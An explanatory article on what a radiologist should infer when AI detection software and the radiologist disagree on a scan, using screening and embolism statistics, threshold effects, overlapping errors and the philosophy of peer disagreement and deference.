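# When a radiologist and an AI disagree and the AI is later shown correct: whom to trust and how to update

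## When a radiologist and an AI read the same scan differently

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Many now work with AI software that examines the same images and marks areas that may show disease. When the radiologist and the software disagree, somebody has to choose which reading to act on, usually long before anyone can know which was right. If the software later proves right, the radiologist has to decide how far to trust it next time. The problem belongs partly to statistics and partly to epistemology, the philosophical study of when beliefs are justified, because it concerns what a person should think when another competent judge disagrees.

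In a hypothetical case, a radiologist reads a 58-year-old woman's routine screening mammogram as normal, but AI software marks a small area in her left breast. The radiologist checks that area again, finds nothing that justifies further tests, and dismisses the mark. The woman receives a normal result. Fourteen months later she notices a lump in the same breast, and a biopsy shows cancer. The AI may have been right and the radiologist wrong, but we don't know whether the mark lay where the cancer later appeared, or how many healthy women the software marked in the same week.

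Software of this sort does one job, such as finding suspicious areas on mammograms, and regulators have cleared many such tools for sale. According to Knowable Magazine, radiology accounted for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026. Most of the evidence on disagreement concerns these single-task tools and does not carry over to general-purpose chatbots, to which anyone can upload an X-ray. The chatbots started out weak but have improved quickly. On the 50 difficult cases of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), radiologists got 83% right and the best model, GPT-5, got about 30%. Two months later, CRASH Lab, the Indian group behind the test, reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) that Gemini 3.0 Pro had scored 51%, compared with 45% for trainee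 radiologists. The group's second version, from 2026, has 200 cases and deducts points for confident errors. Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points on it and the best of 16 models scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, though the strongest models came close to the radiologists on correct answers alone. Radiology-only models that draft whole reports, such as the one in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), fall between chatbots and single-task tools.

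### How a score becomes a flag

Detection software computes numbers before it draws anything on the scan. Google's mammography system is a well-documented example. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested it on past screens of about 45,600 women in Britain's National Health Service. One component of the system takes the four standard pictures, two of each breast, and makes a prediction for the whole examination. Another draws boxes around possible lesions. A third combines their output and gives each box a score, and the highest box score becomes the score for the examination.

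People then choose the operating threshold, the score above which the output counts as a flag. In Google's system, the radiologist sees only the boxes above the threshold, without their scores, so a box that barely passed looks the same as one that passed by a wide margin.

Lowering the threshold at which an AI flags a scan catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial product from Lunit, which funded the work, on a British test set with 318 cancerous breasts. The product scores each mark from 0 to 100, and Lunit recommends a threshold of 10. At that setting it flagged 282 of the 318. At 4.5 it flagged 293, but the share of healthy breasts it left unflagged fell from 87.4% to about 79%, the average for human readers.

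The same threshold can also flag different shares of mammograms depending on the X-ray machine. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, scored 22,673 Swiss screening mammograms with another commercial product. A single threshold of 23 out of 100 flagged 18.6% of them overall, but 23.5% of those from Siemens machines and only 5.0% of those from Philips machines. When they gave each make of machine its own threshold (37 for Siemens, 16 for Philips and 30 for GE), the software flagged 12.7% of mammograms and caught two more cancers than it had with the single threshold.

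Suppose the mark in the invented case scored 30 on this product and the image came from a Siemens machine. Under the general threshold of 23, the software flags the woman, and the radiologist has a disagreement to settle. Under the Siemens threshold of 37, the software marks nothing, so there is no disagreement, and the cancer found 14 months later counts as a miss for both the radiologist and the software.

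Services do reset thresholds while the software is running. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's system silently alongside normal care at two London screening services, using a threshold they had chosen on older mammograms. After about two weeks, the software was flagging 11.3% of women at one service, where the first human reader flagged 3.8%. The researchers raised the threshold without altering the underlying model, and the software flagged 6.7% in the following weeks. A department can therefore sharply reduce or multiply its disagreements with the software by changing the threshold, without changing how well the software distinguishes cancer from healthy tissue.

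### Four outcomes and how to count them

The radiologist and the AI can each flag an examination or not, so there are four possible outcomes: both flag it, neither does, only the AI does (an AI-only flag, as in the invented case), or only the radiologist does (a reader-only flag).

In a separate part of their work, Kelly and colleagues used 39 months of follow-up on 115,973 women, 2,001 of whom were diagnosed with cancer in that time. The base rate, the share of women with the disease, was therefore 1.7%, or 173 in every 10,000. The software flagged 93 of those 173, a sensitivity of 54%. Its specificity, the share of women without cancer it left unflagged, was 94.3%. It wrongly flagged the other 5.7%, or about 560 women in every 10,000 screened. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged women who had cancer, was therefore 93 out of 653, or about 14%. The first human reader of the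 same mammograms had a lower sensitivity (43.7%) and a slightly higher specificity (95.2%), which works out to 75 cancers among 547 flags, also about 14%.

These totals do not show how far the software's flags and the reader's flags overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that the two sets have 60 cancers and 100 healthy women in common. The 10,000 women then divide as follows.

| Outcome | With cancer | Without cancer | All women | Share with cancer |
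|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 60 | 100 | 160 | 38% |
| AI-only flag | 33 | 460 | 493 | 6.7% |
| Reader-only flag | 15 | 372 | 387 | 3.9% |
| Neither flags | 65 | 8,895 | 8,960 | 0.7% |
| Total | 173 | 9,827 | 10,000 | 1.7% |

Disagreements make up 8.8% of examinations here, close to the 9.4% that Warren and colleagues found at one London centre. The positive predictive value is 14% for all AI flags but under 7% for flags that the reader did not share, because many of the true alarms are in the row where both flag. A positive predictive value should therefore be reported with its denominator. Warren and colleagues report 20% for a process that used the same software, but their denominator is the women whom the service would have recalled for further tests after arbitration, a human decision that removes many false alarms.

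The table also includes 387 cases that only the human reader flagged. The software was right in 372 of them, because the woman had no cancer, but AI successes of this kind rarely become anecdotes. The other 15 were cancers that only the human caught, and some such cases can remain even where the software is better on average. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine the hypothetical example of an AI tool that detects 95% of the nodules on chest CT scans while radiologists detect 90%. He expects the radiologists to find some of the 5% that the tool misses, because people and software fail on different nodules.

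Positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate, so test-set results are easy to misread. Of the breasts that Taib and colleagues used, 27% had cancer. At the recommended threshold, the software flagged 282 cancerous and 111 healthy breasts, so 72% of its flags were right. If only 8 of every 1,000 breasts had cancer, the software would flag about 7 cancerous and 125 healthy breasts per 1,000 at the same sensitivity and specificity, and only about 5% of its flags would be right.

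### What the two can disagree about

The table counts a disagreement only when one reading finds something and the other does not. But a radiologist and the software can both flag an examination and still disagree about where the abnormality is. If the radiologist recalls a woman because of a shadow in the right breast and the software has marked the left, a tally by patient counts this as an agreement. One of the centres in the study by Warren and colleagues avoided this by comparing the readings for each breast separately.

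A radiologist and an AI can also flag the same spot but disagree about how suspicious it is. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* covers 194 mammograms with lesions that radiologists had graded on BI-RADS, a standard reporting scale on which 4A means low suspicion and 4B and 4C mean higher suspicion. The malignancy rate was 43.8% among 4A lesions that the AI scored at 35 or higher, and 19.5% among 4B and 4C lesions that it scored below 35. In this small sample, a high AI score was a good reason to look again at a lesion the radiologist had graded 4A, but a low score was a poor reason to dismiss one graded 4B or 4C.

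A radiologist and an AI can notice the same feature and still disagree about whether to recall the patient. British readers grade each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (malignant), and a grade of 3 or more means recall. A reader who gives a 2 may well have seen the feature the software marked and judged it benign. Earlier mammograms often affect that judgment, since a spot that has not changed in three years is less worrying than a new one. Neither Google's system nor the product in the Swiss study takes earlier images into account. Google's system also gives no reason for a recall, so the radiologist cannot tell whether the recall is based on something that the earlier images would explain away.

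In the invented case, the radiologist found nothing at the mark. If the radiologist had seen a faint density there and judged it harmless, the later cancer would point to a mistake of interpretation rather than detection.

### What "shown correct" can rest on

Anyone who claims that the AI was right relies on a reference standard, meaning whatever they accept as the truth. Biopsy is the most reliable standard, but it shows only what the tissue was at one place on one day, and only for patients someone decided to biopsy.

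For everyone else, researchers wait to see whether cancer is found. Warren and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if pathology confirmed it within 39 months of the screen. They generally counted her as healthy only if the screen was normal and so was a follow-up mammogram at least 24 months later. When Kelly and colleagues counted only the cancers found at the original screening, the software's sensitivity was 91%. With the same flags, it was 54% when they added cancers found between screens (interval cancers) and at the next screening round. Only the longer wait can show that a dismissed AI flag was correct, because it allows researchers to count cancers that people missed. But they then also count tumours that may have been invisible, or absent, on the day of the screen.

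Researchers often rely on a panel of experts to judge findings that rarely lead to a biopsy. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) treats the majority verdict of five radiologists on findings such as pneumonia as the correct answer. It scores three other radiologists and a general-purpose model against that verdict using the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and runs from 0 to 1. The three radiologists scored over 0.98 on their best finding when all five panel members agreed, but no higher than 0.72 on any finding when the panel split three to two. Matching a three-to-two majority falls some way short of proving an AI's reading correct, because that reading has only one more vote than the opposite one.

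Even when a biopsy confirms cancer, the software can get too much credit if nobody checks where it placed its mark. Of the 336 women in the Kelly study who later had an interval cancer, the software had flagged 84 (25%). The mark was in the correct breast in 88% of these cases and on the precise lesion in 58%. Chance explains some of the 84 flags, because software that flags 5.7% of healthy women would flag about 19 of 336 women whose mammograms showed no trace of disease.

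Warren and colleagues looked at the same problem in flags that humans had dismissed. Pairs of readers overruled the software on 93 women who turned out to have cancer, and experts had drawn the cancer's position on the images for 84 of them. Among those 84, the software had not located the cancer in 36, had marked only the cancer in 24, and had marked the cancer along with other places in 20. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the software had located one and missed another.

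Location errors were much rarer on the test set that Taib and colleagues used. Requiring the mark to be on the cancer lowered the software's sensitivity only from 88.7% to 87.5%, while the average human reader's fell from 87.5% to 83.2%. The large losses occur among cancers found after a normal screen, as in the invented case. There, the software marked the breast that had the cancer, but a radiologist has to compare the diagnostic images with the old mammogram to find out whether it marked the right spot. If it didn't, the first radiologist was right to dismiss the mark and may still have missed a cancer that the software missed too.

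## Estimating who is probably right before the outcome is known

On the day of the disagreement, the radiologist has two conflicting readings and no biopsy, follow-up or expert panel to settle them. To judge which is probably right, the radiologist needs to know how often each reader is right when one flags the scan and the other doesn't. A reader's overall record doesn't show this because it covers all examinations, most of which both readers get right. The reader who is more accurate overall can be wrong in nearly all of the cases where the two disagree.

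### A disagreement in screening

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 women have a screening mammogram and 60 of them have cancer. The human reader has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%. The AI has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 93%. Real services are not far from this. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives detection rates of 5.1 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens for programmes in Denmark, Sweden and Germany, and *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* reports an AI specificity of 93.0%. (Kelly and colleagues had a higher base rate because they counted cancers over 39 months.)

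The reader flags 45 of the 60 cancers and misses 15. If the AI is as good at finding those 15 as any others, it flags 80% of them, or 12. The reader also leaves 9,443 of the 9,940 healthy women unflagged, and the AI wrongly flags 7% of those, about 661. So when only the AI flags a woman, her chance of having cancer is 12 in about 673, or 1.8%. The same calculation for women flagged only by the reader gives 9 in about 471, or 1.9%.

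When the two disagree, whichever calls the mammogram normal is therefore right about 98% of the time. Their overall accuracy hardly affects this. The reader is correct on 9,488 of the 10,000 women and the AI on 9,292, yet the AI is almost always right when only the reader flags. An AI with higher sensitivity (85%) and specificity (97%) than the reader would be alone in flagging about 13 women with cancer and 283 without, so it would still be wrong in about 96% of those cases.

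A formula gives the same result without the counting:

odds of disease after the disagreement = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the human reading × likelihood ratio of the AI reading

The prior odds are the base rate written as a ratio, here 60 to 9,940, or 0.0060. A likelihood ratio is the share of patients with the disease who get a particular reading divided by the share of patients without it who get that reading. The radiologist gives a normal reading to 25% of women with cancer and 95% of women without it, so the likelihood ratio for a normal reading is 0.25 ÷ 0.95, or 0.26. The AI flags 80% of women with cancer and 7% of women without it, so the likelihood ratio for a flag is 11.4. Multiplying the prior odds by both likelihood ratios gives odds of 0.018, and dividing those odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 1.8%.

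Under this formula, when the AI alone flags a case, the odds that it is right depend more on its false alarm rate than on its sensitivity. Halving the false alarm rate from 7% to 3.5% would double the odds, while raising sensitivity from 80% to 100% would increase them by only a quarter.

### A disagreement over a suspected clot

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung. Doctors order a CT scan for it because they already suspect one, so the base rate is much higher than in screening. Suppose that 1,500 of 10,000 such patients have an embolism. Suppose also that the radiologist has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, and that the AI is slightly worse on both, at 88% and 95%.

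The reader misses 150 emboli, and the AI flags 132 of them. The reader correctly clears 8,245 patients, and the AI wrongly flags about 412 of those. When only the AI flags a patient, the chance of disease is therefore 24%, more than 13 times the figure in screening. It is higher even though this AI is less sensitive and less specific than the reader, while the screening AI was at least more sensitive than its reader. When only the reader flags a patient, the chance of disease is 40%.

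Even when a finding is rare, an AI flag that the radiologist did not share can still probably be right if false alarms are rarer. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* covers 1,534 heart scans on which nobody was looking for clots in the lung. The software flagged 27 scans and was right about 22 of them, including 10 that the original radiologist had missed. False alarms were even rarer than emboli, at 5 in about 1,500 scans, so most of the flags that the radiologist did not share were correct. Yields also vary by finding. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* reports yields within one hospital trust from 5.6% for rib fractures to 46% for emphysema. A radiologist therefore needs figures for the particular finding and kind of patient, which a vendor's headline accuracy does not provide.

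### When both miss the same cancers

Both calculations multiply the two likelihood ratios as if the errors were independent, meaning that the AI finds the same share of the cancers the reader missed as of those the reader found. This is unlikely, because both examine the same image and a tumour hidden behind dense tissue is hard for either to see. The cancers the reader missed are on average more difficult, and much of the AI's 80% comes from easy ones.

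Suppose the AI finds 42 of the 45 cancers that the reader found, but only 6 of the 15 that the reader missed. Its overall sensitivity is still 80%. The table compares this with the independent case, with false alarms unchanged.

| Outcome | Without cancer | With cancer, independent errors | Chance of cancer | With cancer, shared blind spots | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 35 | 36 | 51% | 42 | 55% |
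| AI-only flag | 661 | 12 | 1.8% | 6 | 0.9% |
| Reader-only flag | 462 | 9 | 1.9% | 3 | 0.6% |
| Neither flags | 8,782 | 3 | 0.03% | 9 | 0.10% |

Shared blind spots halve the chance that a flag raised only by the AI is right, and cut the chance for one raised only by the radiologist by two-thirds. They also make it less reassuring when both call a scan clear, because the number of cancers that both miss rises from 3 to 9. These changes occur even though the AI and the radiologist each have the same sensitivity and specificity in both scenarios.

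The formula still works if the second likelihood ratio comes only from patients whom the human reader called normal. Among those patients, the AI flags 40% of the women with cancer and 7% of the women without, so the ratio is 5.7 instead of 11.4. To use the formula this way, a department needs to know how much the reader's errors and the AI's errors overlap, and published data on this are scarce.

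The fullest count comes from women who had already had cancer in one breast. In *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran Lunit's software on the mammograms of 454 such women who developed cancer in the other breast, and compared its results with the radiologists' original readings. Both found 205 of the cancers, only the software found 66, only the radiologists found 38, and neither found 145. The software found 84% of the cancers that the radiologists had found, but only 31% of the 211 that they had missed. If the software's errors had been independent of the radiologists', it would have found about 126 of those 211 rather than 66. Some of the 145 cancers that both missed were probably invisible on any mammogram, since doctors found the cancers that the radiologists missed by other means, such as ultrasound,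 MRI or physical examination.

The figure is similar in ordinary screening. Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, applied the same product to 249,402 Danish screens with 2,033 cancers. They set its threshold so that it found about as many cancers as the first human reader (1,292 and 1,291). But for 23% of the cancers, only one of the two found the tumour. These numbers imply that the software found about 32% of the cancers the first reader missed, half the share expected if the two missed cancers independently.

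Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, tested a different product, Transpara, in the same region, also at the first reader's sensitivity of 64%. Their totals don't show how many of the first reader's missed cancers the software found, but they do set an upper limit. The first reader missed 740 cancers. The second reader or the arbitrator caught 217 of these, and the other 523 were interval cancers. The software flagged 139 interval cancers in all. Even if it found all 217, and the first reader had missed all 139, it would have found only 356 of the 740, or 48%. If the errors were independent, it would have found about 64%, so they cannot have been independent for this product either.

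These figures may be somewhat too low. Both Danish teams counted only cancers found at the screen or within about two years, and no woman had further tests because the software flagged her. When Kühl and colleagues added cancers from the next screening round and from up to seven years after the screen, the software's sensitivity was 35.9% and the first reader's was 31.5%. Some of the software's apparent false alarms in the two-year count may therefore be cancers detected early, although some of the later tumours may not have existed at the time of the screen.

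Studies of emboli often cannot measure how many emboli radiologists and software both miss. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* covers 3,316 patients with a suspected embolism. The radiologists missed 60 emboli and the software missed 23, but the researchers checked only the scans on which the two disagreed. They counted a patient as healthy if both missed the embolism, so the errors appear not to overlap at all.

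False alarms can overlap too, which has the opposite effect because healthy women flagged by both are not among the AI-only flags. If the two shared 135 false alarms in the screening example instead of 35, the AI-only flags would include 561 healthy women instead of 661, and the chance of cancer would rise from 1.8% to 2.1%. The effect is small, and Jung and colleagues found little such overlap, since radiologists had read 25 of the software's 28 false alarms as normal.

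### Which cancers each tends to miss

The overlap also depends on tumour size. In the data from Kühl and colleagues, the first reader found 69% of invasive tumours up to 10 mm across and the software found 62%. For those of 21 to 50 mm, the reader found 46% and the software 57%. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* reports a similar pattern in 26 cancers on which humans and AI had disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those humans missed.

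People may miss the larger tumours because a large tumour is not always distinct. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 7 of the 95 cancers appeared as an asymmetry, an area of denser tissue with no clear counterpart in the other breast. Of these 7, 4 were missed by at least one human first reader and none by the AI. Of the 8 cancers the AI missed, 7 were ordinary masses. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a lone AI flag on a vague asymmetry deserves more weight than the average lone flag, and that the absence of an AI flag on a small, distinct mass deserves less weight than usual.

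### How radiologists combine the two readings

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether radiologists make this calculation correctly. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without seeing an AI's estimate. They treated the average opinion of five chest specialists as the truth. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average.

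To find out why, the researchers took the logarithm of the formula above, which turns the multiplication into a sum in which each reading can be given a weight. Someone who combines the two readings correctly gives both a weight of 1 and calculates the AI's likelihood ratio among patients with the same human reading. In the model that fitted the radiologists best, they gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's only 0.26, and they treated the two readings as independent.

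Radiologists can update in the wrong direction if they ignore the overlap between their own reading and the AI's. Suppose a finding is present in 15% of patients, the radiologist puts its probability at 70%, and the AI gives 30%. On its own, the AI's 30% is evidence for the finding because it is double the base rate, so a radiologist who treats the two readings as independent will raise their estimate. They should lower it, because the AI usually gives a higher number when a radiologist is that suspicious and the finding is real. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although the correct calculation would have lowered them.

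### When a small probability is worth acting on

A probability of 1.8% means the woman almost certainly has no cancer. The radiologist may still be right to recall her, because missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy woman.

Let H be the harm of a needless work-up, including the worry, the extra imaging and sometimes a biopsy, and let B be the benefit of finding the disease now rather than later. If the probability of disease is p, acting brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The benefit is larger when

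p > H ÷ (H + B)

If finding one cancer is worth 49 needless work-ups, then B = 49H and the threshold is 1 in 50, or 2%. The AI-only flag in the screening example falls just below this threshold, because recalling all 673 women would mean 55 needless work-ups for each cancer found. If the radiologist and the AI share blind spots, it would mean 110. At the same values of H and B, the AI-only flag for suspected embolism is well above the threshold, because acting on it would mean about 3 needless work-ups for each clot found.

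Near the threshold, the recall decision depends on numbers that nobody knows precisely. If finding one cancer justifies 99 needless work-ups, the threshold is 1%. The radiologist should then recall the woman if the errors are independent (1.8% probability of cancer) but not if they overlap as in the table (0.9%). Two radiologists who agree about the probability can also disagree about the recall because they value H and B differently. Agarwal and colleagues inferred from the follow-up decisions in their experiment that the median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold at 33%. That figure is for findings on chest X-rays and would be far too high for breast screening, where the probability of cancer after a lone flag would hardly ever reach 33%.

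A service's recall threshold is the probability of cancer in the least suspicious woman still worth recalling, which may be far lower than the service's positive predictive value. In the study by Kühl and colleagues, 22% of the women whom the Danish programme recalled had cancer, but that average includes many obvious cases.

H also depends on the action. A second look at the marked spot takes a minute or two and does the patient no harm, so it is worthwhile even at probabilities well below 1%. In the invented case, the radiologist looked again before dismissing the mark, which was the right first step on these figures. Whether to go further depended on the other evidence available.

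### What the score, earlier images and history add

The calculation so far has treated all AI flags alike, but a score well above the operating threshold is stronger evidence of cancer than one just over it. Suppose that 6 of the 12 women with cancer among the AI-only flags have high scores, but only 66 of the 661 healthy women do. The chance of cancer is then 8.3% for a high-scoring flag and 1.0% for a lower-scoring one, so a 2% threshold separates the two groups. A radiologist whose software hides the scores, as Google's does, can't tell the groups apart and has to use the overall chance of 1.8% for every flag.

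The AI's score is not a probability, so a score of 30 doesn't mean a 30% chance of cancer. Kühl and colleagues had to raise the threshold on Lunit's product from the recommended 10 to about 80 for it to flag roughly as many women as a Danish first reader. A middling score also doesn't rule out cancer when the radiologist has seen nothing. In the study by Jung and colleagues, the median score was 80.9 for cancers the radiologist also found and 33.4 for those only the software found.

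Earlier images are often the best evidence that the radiologist has and the AI lacks. A comparison with the last mammogram enters the formula as one more likelihood ratio. Suppose 80% of falsely marked spots have not changed since that mammogram, compared with 20% of cancers. An unchanged spot has a ratio of 0.25, which lowers the probability of cancer from 1.8% to about 0.5%. A new or growing spot has a ratio of 4, which raises the probability to about 7%, well past the threshold.

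The radiologist can multiply by this ratio only if the comparison with earlier images is new. If the original normal reading already took those images into account, multiplying would count the same evidence twice. A radiologist who had glanced at the old mammogram but not examined that spot would still learn something by going back to it.

Clinical history can change the base rate or the meaning of a finding on the image. Women who have had breast cancer have about twice the usual risk of a new one in the other breast, according to Jung and colleagues. Doubling the prior odds in the screening example would raise the chance of cancer after an AI-only flag from 1.8% to 3.5%, if the reader and the AI performed as well in these women as in others. On a chest X-ray, a cloudy patch may be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is more likely if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer is more likely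 if not. When Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists the clinical history, the radiologists' estimates moved 4% closer to the specialists' verdict on average, a modest improvement but a larger one than from seeing the AI's estimates.

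## Defer, overrule or ask a third reader

A radiologist who puts the chance of cancer at 1.8% after a flag from the AI alone has weighed the flag as evidence. Some philosophers think the software's verdict should instead replace the doctor's wherever the software is more accurate. Others want a doctor to make the final decision, or want to bring in a second doctor whenever the first disagrees with the software.

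### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have mostly discussed disagreement between people. They call someone your epistemic peer on a question if that person is as good at judging it as you are. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends splitting a restaurant bill. You work out that each owes $43, but one friend gets $45. When the two of you disagreed at past dinners, this friend was right as often as you were. Christensen thinks you should now consider the two answers about equally likely. You can't argue that your friend must be wrong because the answer is $43, since that assumes the sum in dispute. You need an independent reason to trust your friend's answer less, such as your friend having drunk more wine.

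You can still reject absurd answers. If your friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, you could keep your own answer, because checking a share against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic and your friend evidently hasn't done it. Christensen returned to the demand for independent reasons in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* (2011), arguing that some of its difficulties also arise for rival views.

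In the mammogram case, the radiologist can't argue that the software is wrong because the breast looks normal, since whether it looks normal is the point in dispute. The software didn't have the earlier mammogram, which is an independent reason to trust its mark less.

Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. Suppose you and an equally good judge watch a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If you were 70% confident that you were right each time you disagreed, then after enough races you would be almost certain that you were the better judge, although you had learned only that the two of you often disagreed. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that you should be 50% confident each time. A radiologist can make the same mistake with software. Most dismissed AI flags never lead to a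 biopsy, so a radiologist who counts each one as a false alarm will trust the software less and less without having checked any of the flags.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that giving both opinions equal weight ignores what the evidence supports. Suppose two people study the same evidence. One correctly gives a hypothesis a 20% chance of being true, and the other wrongly gives it 80%. If they split the difference, both end at 50%, whatever the evidence supports. Kelly thinks the person who judged correctly should move somewhat, because a peer's disagreement may indicate a mistake, but less than halfway. He calls this the Total Evidence View.

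One objection is that people who have judged correctly can't tell that they have. A radiologist who recognises a harmless lymph node may feel no surer than one who mistakes a cancer for a lymph node. Kelly answers that the first is still better justified, because recognising what the evidence supports is a better ground for belief than wrongly thinking you have. He may be right, but this doesn't help either radiologist decide whether to trust their own reading. A department can help more by recording how often marks that radiologists dismissed after a second look turned out to be cancer. Radiologists would then know the second look's error rate, which gives them an independent basis for deciding how much to trust it.

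*Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (Wilson, 2010) traces two problems in Elga's framework to the order in which a person takes account of a disagreement and other evidence. Splitting the difference also gives different answers depending on the order. Suppose two doctors put the chance of disease at 20% and 80%, and a test result quadruples the odds. If they average first, the test moves them from 50% to 80%. If each takes account of the test first, they reach 50% and 94%, which average 72%. Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same answer in any order, which is a good reason to prefer it to averaging.

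### Whether software can be a peer

A peer is usually defined as someone who has the same evidence as you and is equally intelligent, careful and unbiased. Software that never sees earlier mammograms fails the first condition. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) also doubt that words such as "intelligence" and "freedom from bias" apply to software as they do to people.

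Elga's definition is easier to apply. He counts an adviser as your peer if you think the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken when you disagree. Software can meet this condition, depending on whether it or the reader flagged the case. In the screening example, whichever of the two calls the mammogram normal is nearly always right, so the software is the reader's inferior when it alone flags and the reader's superior when only the reader does. In the embolism example, a patient flagged only by the reader has a 40% chance of disease, so the two are nearly peers there.

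Elga extends his "equal weight view" to these unequal cases. He argues that your confidence that you are right should match the chance you would have given yourself of being right in a disagreement of this kind, before considering the disputed question. For a radiologist, the disagreement calculation gives that chance. The view therefore doesn't require a radiologist to treat every AI flag as 50–50.

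It doesn't matter whether software has beliefs, either. Litmus paper has none, yet it is good evidence that a liquid is acid. Kelly imagines a weather machine that enters a certain state before rain and is right 70% of the time, about as often as he and his peers are. He sees no good reason to treat its output differently from a peer's forecast, since both are evidence only because they correlate with rain.

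A radiologist can ask a human colleague for reasons, but can't ask Google's mammography system for them. Kelly compares two people who have explained their reasons to each other to two thermometers that someone has opened up to see how each reached its reading. He agrees that if two equally reliable thermometers stay closed and their readings conflict, the readings should count equally. Google's system is like a closed thermometer, because the radiologist can inspect the place it marked but not its reasoning, and has to judge it by how often it has been right.

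### Deferring to the software

The main argument for deferring to the AI is accuracy. Pozzi and colleagues quote Bjerring and Busch (2021), who think a doctor's "epistemic obligation" requires her to align her verdict with that of a superior AI system. Bjerring and Busch fear that this will undermine patient-centred medicine. They allow that a doctor's practical know-how may sometimes excuse her from following the AI, but they leave it to her to justify the exception.

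Grote and Berens (2020) consider a dermatologist and an AI that classify the same skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. They think deferring to the AI would seem reasonable because it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts, whereas the dermatologist is only one. But they also point out that it is hard to know how much weight to give the AI's answer when nobody can see how the AI reached it.

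Pozzi and colleagues reply that research often overstates the accuracy of medical AI. They add that high accuracy doesn't make a system an expert, and that a doctor who defers to it may be unable to explain the decision to the patient. In screening, overall accuracy is also a poor reason to recall every woman the AI flags, because most flags raised by the AI alone are false alarms, even when the AI is more accurate than the radiologist.

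A defender of deference could answer that the radiologist should adopt the probability a flag implies, rather than treat the flag as a diagnosis. In the screening example, the AI flags 48 of the 60 women with cancer and about 696 of the 9,940 without, so a flagged woman has a 6.5% chance of cancer if nothing else is known about her. This leaves open whether the radiologist may also use other information about her.

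On Keren's (2007) account of epistemic authority, an authority who states a belief gives you a reason to share it and a further reason to disregard your own evidence. Pozzi and colleagues prefer this definition to Zagzebski's (2012) because hers relies on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the intellectual qualities of the person who has it and is hard to apply to software.

Elga describes a less extreme kind of deference, which he calls treating someone as a guru. Suppose you trust a weather forecaster's judgment completely, but you have secretly been seeding the clouds. You shouldn't copy her forecast. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. In symbols, where H is the hypothesis, P′ is the adviser's probability function and X is your extra information:

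your probability of H, given that the adviser has P′ = P′(H | X)

For a radiologist, X could be the earlier mammogram. The radiologist can't get the software's result with that mammogram included, but can estimate it using the likelihood ratios from earlier, 0.25 for an unchanged spot and 4 for a new or growing one. The table gives the chance of cancer when the AI flags a woman's mammogram and the radiologist reads it as normal, assuming the two make errors independently.

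| How the radiologist treats the flag | No earlier mammogram | Spot unchanged | Spot new or growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It replaces all other evidence | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| It replaces the radiologist's reading but not the earlier mammogram | 6.5% | 1.7% | 22% |
| It is one piece of evidence among several | 1.8% | 0.5% | 7% |

With a 2% threshold for recall, a radiologist who lets the flag replace all other evidence recalls all 744 flagged women. A radiologist who treats the software as a guru recalls a flagged woman unless her earlier mammogram shows the same spot. A radiologist who treats the flag as one piece of evidence recalls a flagged woman only if the spot is new or growing.

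The best argument for letting the AI's flag replace other evidence is that people combine evidence badly. Most of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues would probably have done better by copying the AI's estimate than by weighing it against their own. But copying discards the information in the radiologist's reading. In the screening example, a normal reading by the radiologist lowers a flagged woman's chance of cancer from 6.5% to 1.8%, and a suspicious one raises it to 51%. It is therefore better to treat the flag as evidence if the department has figures for disagreements. Without them, a radiologist who combines the two readings by instinct may do worse than one who copies the software.

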